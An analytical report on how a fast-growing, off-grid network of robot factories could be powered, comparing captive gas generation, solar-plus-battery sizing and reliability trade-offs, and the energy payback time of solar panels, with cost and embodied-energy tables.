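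The same reasoning would apply to robots if they were as useful as their advocates expect. If each of the 69,000 robots in the 100 MW example replaced just one US manual worker earning $40,000 a year, their work would be worth $2.8 billion a year. Their power plant would cost about $500 million at the price above, and gas at $4 per thousand cubic feet would add about $30 million a year. Doubling the price of electricity would barely matter to such a network, so the critics' point about cost is much weaker than their point about reliability.

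Older industries offer some reassurance that captive power can be reliable. Occam Edge describes remote gold mines that have run their own islanded power systems successfully. The Agnew mine in Australia reports 99.99% reliability with about half its energy from renewables, backed by conventional generators. Another Australian mine, Gruyere, started with conventional generators and added renewables later. These mines need only tens of megawatts, but heavy industry has used captive power on a much larger scale, including gas plants of several gigawatts for aluminium smelters in the Gulf and coal plants for nickel smelters in Indonesia. The Gulf smelters are particularly relevant because their pots freeze if the power fails for long, though they can also exchange power with the public grid. Plants of that size usually take two or three years to build, so they don't show that captive power can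 be built quickly.

### Can the power supply double every year?

A network that doubled annually would need twice as many generators and twice as much gas every year. Starting from 100 MW and burning 0.2 billion cubic feet a day per gigawatt, the requirements would be:

| Years after the start | Load (GW) | Generators added that year, without spares (GW) | Gas (billion cubic feet a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
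| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 102 | 51 | 20 |

Powering the first few years without a utility looks feasible for a rich buyer. Five manufacturers supply 94% of the equipment that Thomas could identify: Caterpillar (33%), GE Vernova (32%), the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy (14%), the engine maker Jenbacher (11%) and ProEnergy, which rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines (4%). Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. In December 2026 ERock, a Houston company, announced an agreement to supply generators for a 486 MW campus in Texas (Proctor 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*).

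Delivery times matter more to a growing network than to a data centre, because the network must order for the size it will have when the machines arrive. The wait for a new large turbine in the US is roughly six years, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. A network doubling every year would be 64 times bigger by then, so a 100 MW network would need to order 6.4 GW of turbines today. Engines suit this growth much better because they arrive sooner. The developer of the Monarch campus in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. After a wait of 8 to 19 months, the network would be only 1.6 to 3 times bigger.

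Prices vary with the equipment and services the buyer gets. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, agreed to pay the aircraft start-up Boom Supersonic $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines, or about $1,000 per kilowatt for the machines alone. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over another firm's orders for up to 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators. That is $2,000 per kilowatt, including engineering and construction. The utility American Electric Power exercised a $2.65 billion option for Bloom fuel cells. If this covers the 900 MW planned at a campus in Wyoming, as Thomas suspects, the price is about $2,900 per kilowatt.

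By year six or seven, the network would need more than some of its suppliers could make. Bloom makes about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and plans to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026. All 2 GW would meet the network's needs in year five but not in year six, when it would need 3.2 GW. Boom hopes to make 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030, which would be enough for year six but not year seven. To buy a supplier's entire output, the network would have to outbid every data centre and utility that wanted the same machines. It would need more gas than a pipeline the size of Project Jupiter's could carry in year five, and by year ten it would burn about a fifth as much gas as the US now produces.

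A network could avoid pipeline companies by building on a gas field and drilling its own wells. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that oil and gas companies already see their leases in west Texas as a way into the data-centre market. Suppose a good new shale well yields 10 million cubic feet a day at first and 4 million a year later. Two wells would supply the 100 MW site in its first year. In the second year the network would need 40 million cubic feet a day, but the old wells would provide only 8 million, so it would have to drill three or four more. This is practical for a few years, but the drilling would have to keep accelerating, and good locations would run out.

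The network could also try to make its own generators. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX has started to make turbine blades in-house, though it still buys or rents complete turbines. Blades are among the hardest parts to copy because they have to survive gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal. Piston engines are a more realistic choice for a young network because they are mostly cast iron and steel, and a factory that already machines robot parts could make many of their components. Building them would take little energy compared with what they generate, so the fuel supply would probably limit a gas-powered network long before the energy needed to build its engines did.

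## Can solar panels and batteries run factories around the clock?

Solar power needs no pipelines or drilling, so it would remove the fuel limit on a gas-powered network. But panels produce nothing at night, less in winter, and sometimes too little for days under cloud. In a desert, enough panels and batteries could probably supply a constant 100 MW for about 99% of the year, at a cost that useful robots would easily earn back. No factory of that size appears to run on solar and batteries alone yet.

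### Sizing a system for 100 MW

A constant 100 MW load uses 2,400 MWh a day. One megawatt of peak capacity (MWp) is enough panels to produce 1 MW in standard full sun. At a capacity factor of 25%, typical of a desert array that turns to follow the sun, each MWp makes 6 MWh a day, so the site needs at least 400 MWp. The batteries have to cover about 14 hours of darkness in midwinter, which takes 1,400 MWh. Panels make little around dawn and dusk, so 1,600 MWh is safer.

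Battery losses make the required array slightly larger. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a battery returns 90% of the energy it takes in. If the batteries deliver 1,500 MWh a day, the panels must make about 170 MWh extra, which raises the array to roughly 430 MWp.

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) reached almost the same size from different assumptions. For a 627 MW data centre in West Texas, it chose 2,705 MW of panels and 903 MW of ten-hour batteries, or 431 MW of panels and 1,440 MWh of batteries per 100 MW of load. The sizing uses average values, and S&P Global notes that the system would not fully power the site through several dim days in a row or while snow lay on the panels.

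Winter and cloudy weather require a much larger system. If each MWp makes only 4 MWh on an ordinary December day, the array has to grow to about 640 MWp. If clouds then halve its output for five days, the site falls short by about 1,300 MWh a day, or 6,400 MWh in all, four times the capacity of the night-time battery. At S&P's prices, that much extra storage would cost about $1.3 billion, while doubling the array would cost about $700 million. Designers therefore tend to add panels and waste the surplus on sunny days.

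One of Newkirk and colleagues' designs, for a data centre in the southern Californian desert, has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. The centre's rated load is 65 MW, but its average load is nearer 50 MW, so a steady 100 MW load would need about twice as much, or 890 MWp of panels and 2,100 MWh of batteries. Their systems meet the full load in 99% of hours. Some of the panel capacity allows for ageing, because the panels lose about 14% of their output over 25 years. In a similar design for Albuquerque, the array's peak output is about eight times the load, the battery is full within a few hours of sunrise, and most of the midday output is wasted.

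A solar field of 890 MWp would cover about 15 square kilometres at Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt. *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) assumes 50 MWp per square kilometre, which gives about 18 square kilometres. The robot plant in the earlier example has a tenth of a square kilometre of floor, so the solar field would be at least 150 times the factory's floor area and hard to hide.

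### Why the last few per cent cost most

To run without interruption on solar and batteries alone, a site needs enough panels to power it and refill the batteries on the gloomiest day of the year. *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (Vernon, 2024) calculates the array needed to supply a constant 100 MW in four south-western US cities, each with 18 hours of batteries. Tucson needs 1,477 MW of panels, because each megawatt would make only 1.6 MWh on the city's worst day. El Paso needs 3,017 MW and San Antonio 4,216 MW.

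If diesel generators supply about 1% of the year's electricity, those arrays shrink to 583, 606 and 851 MW. In El Paso, supplying that last 1% with solar would take another 2,400 MW of panels, which would cost $2.4 billion at Vernon's price of $1,000 per kilowatt. Generators for the whole 100 MW would cost about $80 million. The generators' share may be higher than 1%, because the formula in Vernon's published code adds up what a 100 MW array would generate on the worst days instead of the site's shortfall. Even at 3%, the generators would be far cheaper than the panels.

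| Source | Place | How it covers dark days | Panels (MW) | Batteries (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 25% capacity factor | It doesn't | 400 | 1,400–1,600 |
| S&P Global | West Texas | It doesn't | 431 | 1,440 |
| Vernon | Tucson | Diesel, about 1% of energy | 583 | 1,800 |
| Newkirk and colleagues | Southern California | Extra panels, for 99% of hours | 890 | 2,100 |
| Vernon | Tucson | Extra panels, for every hour | 1,477 | 1,800 |

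Average sunshine is a poor basis for choosing a site. Newkirk and colleagues modeled 4,317 locations across the continental US and found that cost follows sunlight during the worst five days of the year much more closely than the yearly total. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the first and 61 cents at the second.

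The amount of reliability worth buying depends on what an idle hour costs. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of one AI chip at $2.40, its rental price in 2025. At that price, going from 90% to 99% uptime is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each further "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. They tested a site in each US climate zone. Reaching 99% was worth the cost everywhere except Seattle, and reaching 99.9% was not worth it anywhere.

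Valuing the robots' work leads to a similar conclusion. The 69,000 robots in the 100 MW example would do $2.8 billion of work a year, or about $3.20 for every kilowatt-hour the site uses. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% is worth about 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth less than 3 cents. A factory network in a good location should probably settle for 99% and reserve its batteries for essential loads during shortages. If it smelted its own aluminium, a full 2,100 MWh battery could keep the 5 MW of smelting pots hot for more than two weeks.

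### Adding gas or hydrogen

Most proposals for off-grid solar keep some gas. In a December 2024 white paper, Baranko and colleagues from Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe estimated the cost of such systems for data centres that train AI models in the US southwest. They estimated that powering a site with 44% of its energy from solar and batteries costs about the same as using gas alone (pv magazine USA, *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models*). At 90% solar, power costs $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone (North American Clean Energy, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*). For the 100 MW example, that adds $20 million a year, less than 1% of the value of the robots' work.

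Baranko and colleagues also found enough land near gas pipelines for 1,200 GW of these systems, and 95% of that land is privately owned. They attribute the lack of real examples to inertia and to data-centre designers' worries about reliability. The worries about reliability were reasonable at the time. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* recommends the same mix of 90% solar and 10% gas, which reduces battery costs, but in August 2025 it still called this "an unproven approach".

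Brown gives a formula that explains why designers stop at around 90%. Backup costs 11.5 + 0.6x euros per megawatt-hour of everything the site uses, where x is the percentage of energy that comes from the backup. The 11.5 is the cost of a generator big enough to carry the whole load, and the 0.6x is the cost of gas. Backup costs €17.50 at 10% and €12.10 at 1%, because the generator costs the same however seldom it runs. Cutting the share of gas from 10% to 1% would therefore save the 100 MW site less than €5 million a year, too little to buy many more panels.

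If gas supplied 10% of its power, the example site would burn about 2 million cubic feet of gas a day on average instead of 20 million. It would still need the full 20 million on a completely dark day, so a pipeline would have to be as big as one for a site that ran on gas alone. Trucks would be much more realistic, because the site would need about 900 tankers of liquefied gas a year instead of more than 9,000. With a week's supply in tanks, it could also keep running during a dispute with a supplier.

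Hydrogen could replace the gas at sites with suitable underground salt deposits. Electrolysers would use surplus summer power to split water, the site would store the hydrogen in a cavern dissolved out of the salt, and fuel cells would turn it back into electricity in winter. Only about a third of the energy survives the round trip, but the surplus would otherwise go to waste. According to *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, adding hydrogen saves a 1 GW data centre $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone.

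That saving comes to $126 for every megawatt-hour the centre uses, about as much as S&P's entire cost for solar power in West Texas. It is large more because batteries are an expensive way to carry summer energy into winter than because hydrogen is cheap. A 100 MW site could not count on saving a tenth as much, since caverns and electrolysers cost more per unit at a small scale. Covering the five-day shortage in the example would take about 400 tonnes of hydrogen, which is a lot to keep in steel tanks if there is no salt nearby for a cavern.

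### Stopping at night

Working only in daylight would require far less power equipment but leave expensive robots idle for 15 hours a day. A network that ran its 100 MW load for the other nine hours would use 900 MWh a day, which 150 MWp of panels could supply on an average day with a small battery to smooth out passing clouds. But its robots would do only 37.5% as much work as they would running around the clock. At the $100,000 each that Davidson and Hadshar assume, the 69,000 robots cost $6.9 billion, while the panels and batteries that keep them working at night cost about $1.4 billion at S&P's prices.

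If the network worked only in daylight, it would need about 115,000 more robots to do the same work, but it would save roughly $900 million on power equipment. Night work is therefore cheaper unless a robot costs less than about $8,000. Robots that sit idle at night should also last more years, which raises this break-even price somewhat. But for a network meant to double every year, the amount it has to build now matters most, and leaving factories idle at night would also slow its growth.

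Stopping only on the few darkest days is much more economical. Vernon estimates that a solar data centre would run short of power on 10 to 20 days a year. He argues that its owner should slow the computers down on those days and buy 1% more of them instead of generators, since generators cost $800 per kilowatt and a data centre about $40,000. A robot and its share of the computers cost roughly $73,000 per kilowatt of load, so 1% more robots would cost about as much as the generators. Extra robots would presumably be the better choice if avoiding fuel deliveries mattered.

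### Direct current, and the value of speed

Panels, batteries and computer chips use direct current, while the grid and most factory motors use alternating current. A conventional solar site converts its power to alternating current and then back to direct current for the chips. Newkirk and colleagues found that a system using direct current throughout costs 18% less on average than this arrangement, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. About half of the saving comes from lower energy losses and half from equipment the site doesn't need to buy.

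In West Texas, a data centre with 100,000 chips, which draws about 100 MW on average, would pay 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 33. The lower price is still about twice S&P's figure of 13 cents for the same region, partly because S&P's system doesn't allow for cloudy spells. At 27 cents, power for the 100 MW factory network would cost about $240 million a year, less than a tenth of the value of its robots' work.

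This factory could use direct current more easily than most, because robot chargers and computers take 94 of the 100 MW in the example and only the 6 MW of machining would need converters. Engineers would have to accept some risk, since Newkirk and colleagues say some of the safety equipment for such systems is not yet on the market. Direct current is harder to interrupt after a fault because its voltage does not drop to zero many times a second, as alternating current's does.

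Gas is cheaper for a large site if time doesn't matter. S&P estimates that power from a West Texas gas plant costs $61 per megawatt-hour, less than half the cost of solar. However, *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) estimates that gas power costing $47 to generate comes to about $114 once the site has paid for everything it needs, including standby charges. For sites below about 30 MW in eastern Colorado, Newkirk and colleagues find that solar with batteries is cheaper than gas turbines, because small turbines are inefficient and expensive while solar costs about the same per unit at any size. A network starting with one or two factories would be in that range.

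Newkirk and colleagues then include the value of chips that sit idle while the power plant is being built. They assume a solar site takes two years to build, gas turbines about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years. With these assumptions, direct-current solar is the cheapest choice in 85% of US locations. The share falls to 55% if the gas plant takes three years. An earlier version of the study, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, gave a range of 70–89%.

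The comparison is less favourable to solar than it looks, because the model includes gas turbines but no piston engines. Buyers who can get engines or rented turbines, as the Monarch campus and xAI did, will often get power from gas at least as quickly as from solar. The study better supports the conclusion that solar is better than waiting for a large turbine or a grid connection.

### What has been built

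The best-known working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where the data-centre developer Crusoe runs computers on solar panels and hundreds of used electric-car batteries. The battery recycler Redwood Materials supplied the batteries, which can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh. The companies built the system in just under four months, according to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*, and started it up in June 2025. It first powered a data centre with 2,000 AI chips, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries*.

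Crusoe (2026) announced in March that the system had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which means about 40 hours of downtime. The company's cloud service reached 99.9% by using the grid as a backup. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* notes that data centres usually want at least 99.9%, and that Redwood does not explain its figure. The figure might measure how often the equipment was ready to run rather than the share of energy that came from the sun.

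The battery was also very large for its load. Crusoe is expanding from four modular data centres to 24, which it describes as nearly seven times the computing on the same energy system. ESS News gives the new load as 20 MW, so the original load was about 3 MW. The 63 MWh battery could carry that for some 21 hours, a ratio close to that in Newkirk and colleagues' design. For a 20 MW load, the same battery stores about three hours of energy, and it cannot deliver more than 12 MW at once. Unless Crusoe adds more batteries, the expanded site will have to take most of its night-time power from the grid.

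So the seven months are good evidence that a small solar site with plenty of storage can run reliably through a Nevada autumn, but weak evidence about a 100 MW site or a complete winter. Crusoe seems to expect more from solar at small scale. In Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, says solar and batteries suit smaller data centres that would complement gigawatt-scale ones. The company has also agreed to buy 12 GWh of iron-air batteries, which work by rusting iron and suit long periods without sun. They would hold enough energy to run the 100 MW example for five days.

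A larger precedent in heavy industry is the hydrogen and ammonia plant that Envision, a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries, opened at Chifeng in Inner Mongolia in 2025. Envision describes the plant's power system as off-grid. The planned output is 320,000 tonnes of ammonia a year, which would take an average of 365 MW at about 10 MWh per tonne. The electrolysers can speed up and slow down with the weather, and stored hydrogen keeps the ammonia reactors supplied when they slow down. The plant also uses wind, which often blows at night. It shows that off-grid renewable power can supply a flexible load several times the size of the example, but robots that have to work through the night are harder to power.

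### Prices, delivery and growth

Battery prices have fallen fast enough to make older studies look pessimistic. In April 2024, Vernon assumed an installed cost of $350 per kilowatt-hour, while S&P's March 2026 figure works out to about $210. Battery packs now account for less than half of the installed cost. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (December 2025) put the average pack price for all uses at $108, and packs for stationary storage averaged $70, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. The cheapest pack BloombergNEF found cost $50 per kilowatt-hour. At $70, the packs for a 2,100 MWh system would cost about $150 million.

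Panels are an even smaller part of the cost of a solar farm. In April 2024 Vernon put the world price of panels at about $120 per kilowatt, and the US price at up to $300 because of tariffs and other trade barriers. S&P puts the cost of a complete US solar farm at $1,118 per kilowatt. Most of the difference pays for steel, wiring, inverters, labour and the developer's costs, and robots could do much of the labour.

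Delivery is slower than the Sparks project suggests. Industry experts told Newkirk and colleagues that a combined solar and battery project takes 16 to 24 months, and that a large order for the material in the batteries' positive electrodes takes about 12 months. If export restrictions forced buyers to start a new production base, that would take 18 to 36 months. A network that doubles every year would quadruple during a 24-month project, but would grow only about 26% if it could repeat the four-month Sparks build on a large scale.

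Buying enough equipment would be easy at first and very hard later. At 890 MWp of panels and 2,100 MWh of batteries for each 100 MW of load, a network that started at 100 MW and doubled every year would have to add about 14 GWp of panels and 34 GWh of batteries in its fifth year. In its tenth year it would have to add about 450 GWp and 1,100 GWh. The world has recently installed roughly 600 GWp of panels a year, so by then the network would need to make most of its own panels and supply the energy to make them.

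## How long does a solar panel take to repay the energy used to make it?

By the usual measure, which suits panels that feed a public grid, a solar panel repays the energy used to make it in about a year. If a factory network made its panels with its own solar electricity and needed batteries to run overnight, the whole system would probably take about two years to repay its energy.

Energy payback time is a system's embodied energy divided by the energy it produces in a year:

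payback time = embodied energy ÷ yearly output

If 1 kWp of panels took 1,500 kWh to make and install, and generated 1,500 kWh a year, its payback time would be one year. Most studies do the sum in primary energy. They count the panel's electricity as the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same amount:

payback time = embodied primary energy ÷ (yearly electricity ÷ grid efficiency)

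Grid efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. At 35%, each kilowatt-hour from the panel counts as 2.86 kWh of fuel.

### Published estimates, and the effect of place

The most widely quoted figures come from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. The July 2026 edition of its *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the payback time at "approximately 1 year, depending on the location". According to the May 2025 edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025), systems made in Europe repay their energy in about 1.1 years when installed in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. Rooftop systems with Chinese-made modules take 1.0 to 1.3 years across Europe.

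A solar panel repays the energy used to make it sooner in a sunnier place. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems 2026*, from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS, 2026), lists average yields by country. A large solar plant generates 810 kWh a year per kWp of capacity in Norway, 978 in Germany, 1,541 in the US and 1,808 in South Africa. The same panel would repay its energy 2.2 times as fast in South Africa as in Norway.

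Published payback times can differ between countries by much more than sunlight explains. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports earlier Fraunhofer ISE figures for one Chinese-made module, which had a payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. The Canadian time is 3.2 times as long, but Indian rooftops generate only about 1.4 times as much per kWp, according to the yields in the 2026 inventories. Most of the remaining factor of 2.3 probably comes from grid efficiency. India's coal stations lose most of the energy in their fuel, so each kilowatt-hour of solar power there is credited with saving a lot of fuel. The credit is smaller in Canada, which gets most of its electricity from dams. An off-grid factory displaces no grid electricity, so this part of the difference does not apply to it.

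### Where the energy goes

The 2026 inventories cover the energy used at each step of production. For the silicon steps, they combine audited data from 83 factories (82 in China) that wanted to qualify for French solar tenders between 2022 and 2025. I use them for 1 kWp of TOPCon panels, the type that now dominates the market. At 232 watts per square metre, 1 kWp takes 4.3 square metres.

Production starts in an arc furnace that smelts quartz with coke and charcoal, using 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram of raw silicon. The Siemens process, which purifies the silicon as a gas and regrows it on hot rods as polysilicon, takes 52.7 kWh per kilogram, more than any other silicon step. The alternative is a fluidised bed, in which the gas deposits silicon on small floating grains at 600–700°C instead of about 1,100°C. In the inventory, the fluidised bed uses only 10.8 kWh per kilogram, but it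 also uses 0.84 kg of silicon tetrachloride, which takes energy to make elsewhere. Fluidised beds made about 10% of the world's polysilicon in 2024.

The next machine melts the polysilicon and slowly pulls a round crystal, called an ingot, out of the melt, using 13.1 kWh per kilogram. Square cells fit a panel better than round ones, so saws trim the ingot into a square brick, and 1.81 kg of ingot yields only 1 kg of brick. The trimmings are pure enough to melt again, and they now make up nearly half of a new ingot. Matthias Stucki, one of the inventory's compilers, singles out this recycling as a big change since the 2020 edition in pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*. Recycling saves polysilicon, but remelting the trimmings takes as much electricity as melting them the first time.

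Diamond wire then slices the brick into wafers 0.13 mm thick. Each cut turns another 0.05 mm of silicon into dust, and factories recycle very little of it. With these losses included, 1 kWp needs about 2.04 kg of new polysilicon, which matches Fraunhofer ISE's figure of 2.0 grams per watt for 2024. In 2004 the figure was 16 grams per watt. At today's electricity use per kilogram, making the 2004 amount would take almost 800 kWh per kWp, compared with about 100 kWh for the 2024 amount.

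Turning wafers into cells takes 16.6 to 19.9 kWh per square metre, depending on how the factory deposits one thin layer of silicon. This is one of the weaker estimates in the chain because the inventory table in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026), presented in June, takes it from a 2019 study of manufacturing costs, not from the 83 factories.

The rest of the system comes from ordinary heavy industry. The panels contain about 42 kg of glass, 5.4 kg of plastic and 4.6 kg of aluminium frame per kWp. The table below uses the energy values from the robot example for aluminium, copper and plastics. The other assumptions are 12 MJ per kilogram of glass, 40 kg of mounting steel, 20 kWh for assembling the panels, and 120 kWh for the inverter, transformer and cables.

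| Step, per kWp | Electricity (kWh) | Fuel (kWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw silicon, 2.2 kg | 27 | 31 | Inventory |
| Polysilicon, 2.0 kg | 99 | 12 | Inventory |
| Ingot and brick | 47 | – | Inventory |
| Wafers | 11 | – | Inventory |
| Cells | 79 | – | Inventory |
| Panel assembly | 20 | – | Assumed |
| Glass | 15 | 125 | Inventory weight, assumed energy |
| Plastics and copper | 16 | 110 | Inventory weight, assumed energy |
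| Aluminium frame | 69 | 22 | Inventory weight, smelting and refining energy |
| Mounting steel | 30 | 226 | Assumed weight |
| Inverter, transformer and cables | 60 | 60 | Assumed |
| Total | 473 | 586 | |

The total is about 1,060 kWh per kWp. The silicon steps, from quartz to finished cells, use more than half of the electricity but only 29% of all the energy. Mounting steel takes more than twice as much energy as polysilicon. As a loose check, Stucki's figures for rooftop systems in central Europe attribute 12.4 of the 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to the modules, or 63%, which is close to their 64% share of the energy in the table.

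An open network could avoid using part of this energy by importing cells. The cells for 1 kWp weigh about 1.3 kg and take roughly 300 kWh to make, so importing them would save a lot of energy for little weight. China made 90% of the world's cells in 2024, so most of the energy to make them would come from Chinese power stations.

The real total is probably higher than 1,060 kWh because the table leaves out process chemicals, transport and the factories themselves. IEA PVPS also warns that the factories may be more efficient than average, since the French tenders favour panels with low emissions.

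### Why primary energy misleads off the grid

Fraunhofer ISE's one-year payback implies a higher figure. To compare older studies, the institute assumed 1,700 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year, a system that delivers 73.6% of its rated output over its lifetime, and a grid efficiency of 35%. Under those conditions, 1 kWp generates 1,250 kWh of electricity a year, which the grid would need 3,575 kWh of primary energy to supply. A system with a one-year payback therefore embodies 3,575 kWh of primary energy per kWp.

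The table's total is only about 1,940 kWh of primary energy, which would give a payback time of 0.54 years. The omissions explain part of the gap. Older data probably explain much of the rest, since Fraunhofer ISE's regional comparison assumes panels that are 19.9% efficient, against 23.2% here.

Both figures rise when an off-grid network has to supply all the energy as electricity. The primary convention counts a kilowatt-hour of coal burned in a steelworks as one unit and a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as 2.86, so each kilowatt-hour from the panel appears to offset almost three kilowatt-hours of coal heat. But a network without coal or gas has to make that heat with its own electricity, and an ordinary electric heater turns a kilowatt-hour of electricity into only a kilowatt-hour of heat.

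About 30% of the table's primary energy is fuel. Applying that share to a one-year payback gives

0.70 × 1 year + 0.30 × 2.86 years = 1.56 years.

The electric part of the payback time doesn't change, because the conversion applies equally to the electricity going in and coming out, so only the fuel part grows. Replacing each unit of fuel with one unit of electricity is a simplification, because electric glass furnaces and hydrogen steelmaking should need less energy than the fuel they replace, while making plastics from water and carbon dioxide would need considerably more.

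*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues) counts only non-renewable energy when calculating payback time. By this measure, if solar power ran every furnace and factory in the chain, almost none of the embodied energy would count, and the payback time would fall to nearly zero. The measure makes sense for estimating how much fossil fuel a panel saves, but it is useless for deciding whether the network should use its limited electricity to make more panels or more robots.

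While a network still runs on gas, primary energy is the right measure because it counts the fuel burned. If the network's engines are 45% efficient and gas also replaces the coal and oil used in manufacturing, making 1 kWp of panels would take roughly 7,700 cubic feet of gas. That costs about $31 at $4 per thousand cubic feet. Making the panels for the 890 MWp array in the last section's 100 MW example would take about as much gas as the same engines would burn supplying a steady 100 MW for 13 months. So a network with a gas supply could quite easily provide the energy to make the panels for its first solar fields.

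In delivered terms, the one-year payback implies about 1,950 kWh per kWp, against 1,060 from the table. A reasonable working figure is 1,500 kWh, roughly halfway between them. Here is what it implies in different places:

| Place | Yearly output (kWh per kWp) | Payback at 1,500 kWh (years) | Range, 1,060–1,950 kWh (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 810 | 1.9 | 1.3–2.4 |
| Germany | 978 | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
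| World average | 1,335 | 1.1 | 0.8–1.5 |
| United States | 1,541 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.3 |
| South Africa | 1,808 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Desert, panels that follow the sun | 2,190 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |

A good desert site therefore shortens the payback time by more than the change of convention lengthens it. The desert figure is slightly too low, because panels that follow the sun need more steel than fixed ones. Another 20 kg of steel per kWp would add about three weeks to the payback time.

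### Adding batteries and wasted sunshine

The payback times above assume that somebody uses everything the panels generate, but an off-grid site with an array sized for winter wastes power on sunny days. If the site discards a share of its output, the payback time grows by a simple rule:

payback with waste = payback ÷ (1 − share discarded)

If 25% of a panel's output is discarded, an energy payback time of one year becomes 1.33 years. The 890 MWp array in the 100 MW example could generate about 1,950 GWh a year at a capacity factor of 25%, but the site would use about 870 GWh. Batteries would lose some of the difference, and the site would discard about half of the array's potential output.

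Batteries add embodied energy without generating electricity, and the amount is less certain than for panels. The 2026 inventories include a lithium-ion pack, but it is a nickel-based design carried over from an earlier edition, while most new grid batteries use iron phosphate. In the robot example, cells are assumed to take 150 MJ per kilogram to make and to store 0.2 kWh per kilogram. That is about 210 kWh of embodied energy for each kilowatt-hour of storage, or 250 kWh with an allowance for containers, cooling and electronics.

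At 1,500 kWh per kWp of panels and 250 kWh per kilowatt-hour of batteries, the designs from the last section compare as follows:

| Design for a 100 MW load | Panels (MWp) | Batteries (MWh) | Embodied energy (GWh) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in daylight only | 150 | – | 225 | 0.7 |
| S&P Global, no allowance for dark spells | 431 | 1,440 | 1,010 | 1.1 |
| Vernon, Tucson, with diesel for about 1% | 583 | 1,800 | 1,320 | 1.5 |
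| Newkirk and colleagues, 99% of hours | 890 | 2,100 | 1,860 | 2.1 |
| Vernon, Tucson, every hour on solar | 1,477 | 1,800 | 2,670 | 3.0 |

Covering the last few hours takes a lot of energy as well as money. In Tucson, a few diesel generators halve the payback time. The design that covers 99% of hours has a payback time of 1.7 to 2.6 years, depending on which estimate of the panels' embodied energy is right. If the batteries took twice as much energy to make as assumed, the central estimate would rise from 2.1 to about 2.7 years.

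The network could shorten these times by using energy it would otherwise discard. If it used half of that energy for work that can wait for the sun, such as splitting water into hydrogen for steelmaking, the payback time would fall from 2.1 to about 1.3 years, not counting the extra equipment. This may be easier than making panels with less energy. Fraunhofer ISE found that payback times fell by 12.8% each time the world's cumulative production of panels doubled. At that rate, halving the payback time takes about five doublings, or 15 years if cumulative production keeps growing by 27% a year. Much lighter thin-film panels might halve it sooner, but factories do not yet make them on a comparable scale.

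### The old claim that solar never pays back

Some critics have argued that solar panels in cloudy countries never repay the energy invested in them. In the best-known example, a 2016 paper in *Energy Policy*, Ferroni and Hopkirk estimated that a square metre of panels in Switzerland would generate about 2,200 kWh of electricity over 25 years but require about 2,660 kWh, returning only 0.8 kWh for each kWh invested.

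Much of this result came from the energy inputs that Ferroni and Hopkirk chose to count. They attributed about a third of the total input to labour and capital, and another eighth to coping with solar's variable output. Raugei and co-authors replied in the same journal in 2017 that analysts do not normally count these inputs for other technologies, including nuclear power, which Ferroni and Hopkirk had compared with solar. Raugei and co-authors also found outdated data and double counting, and concluded that the true return was about ten times higher.

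Ferroni and Hopkirk also assumed that making and installing the panels took nearly 1,400 kWh per square metre, so their figures would give a return of only about 1.6 even without labour, capital and variability. The working figure of 1,500 kWh per kWp comes to about 350 kWh per square metre, and modern panels also generate more from the same area. On a Swiss rooftop yielding 924 kWh a year per kWp, today's panels would repay their energy in about 1.6 years and generate about 14 times that energy over 25 years, before counting storage.

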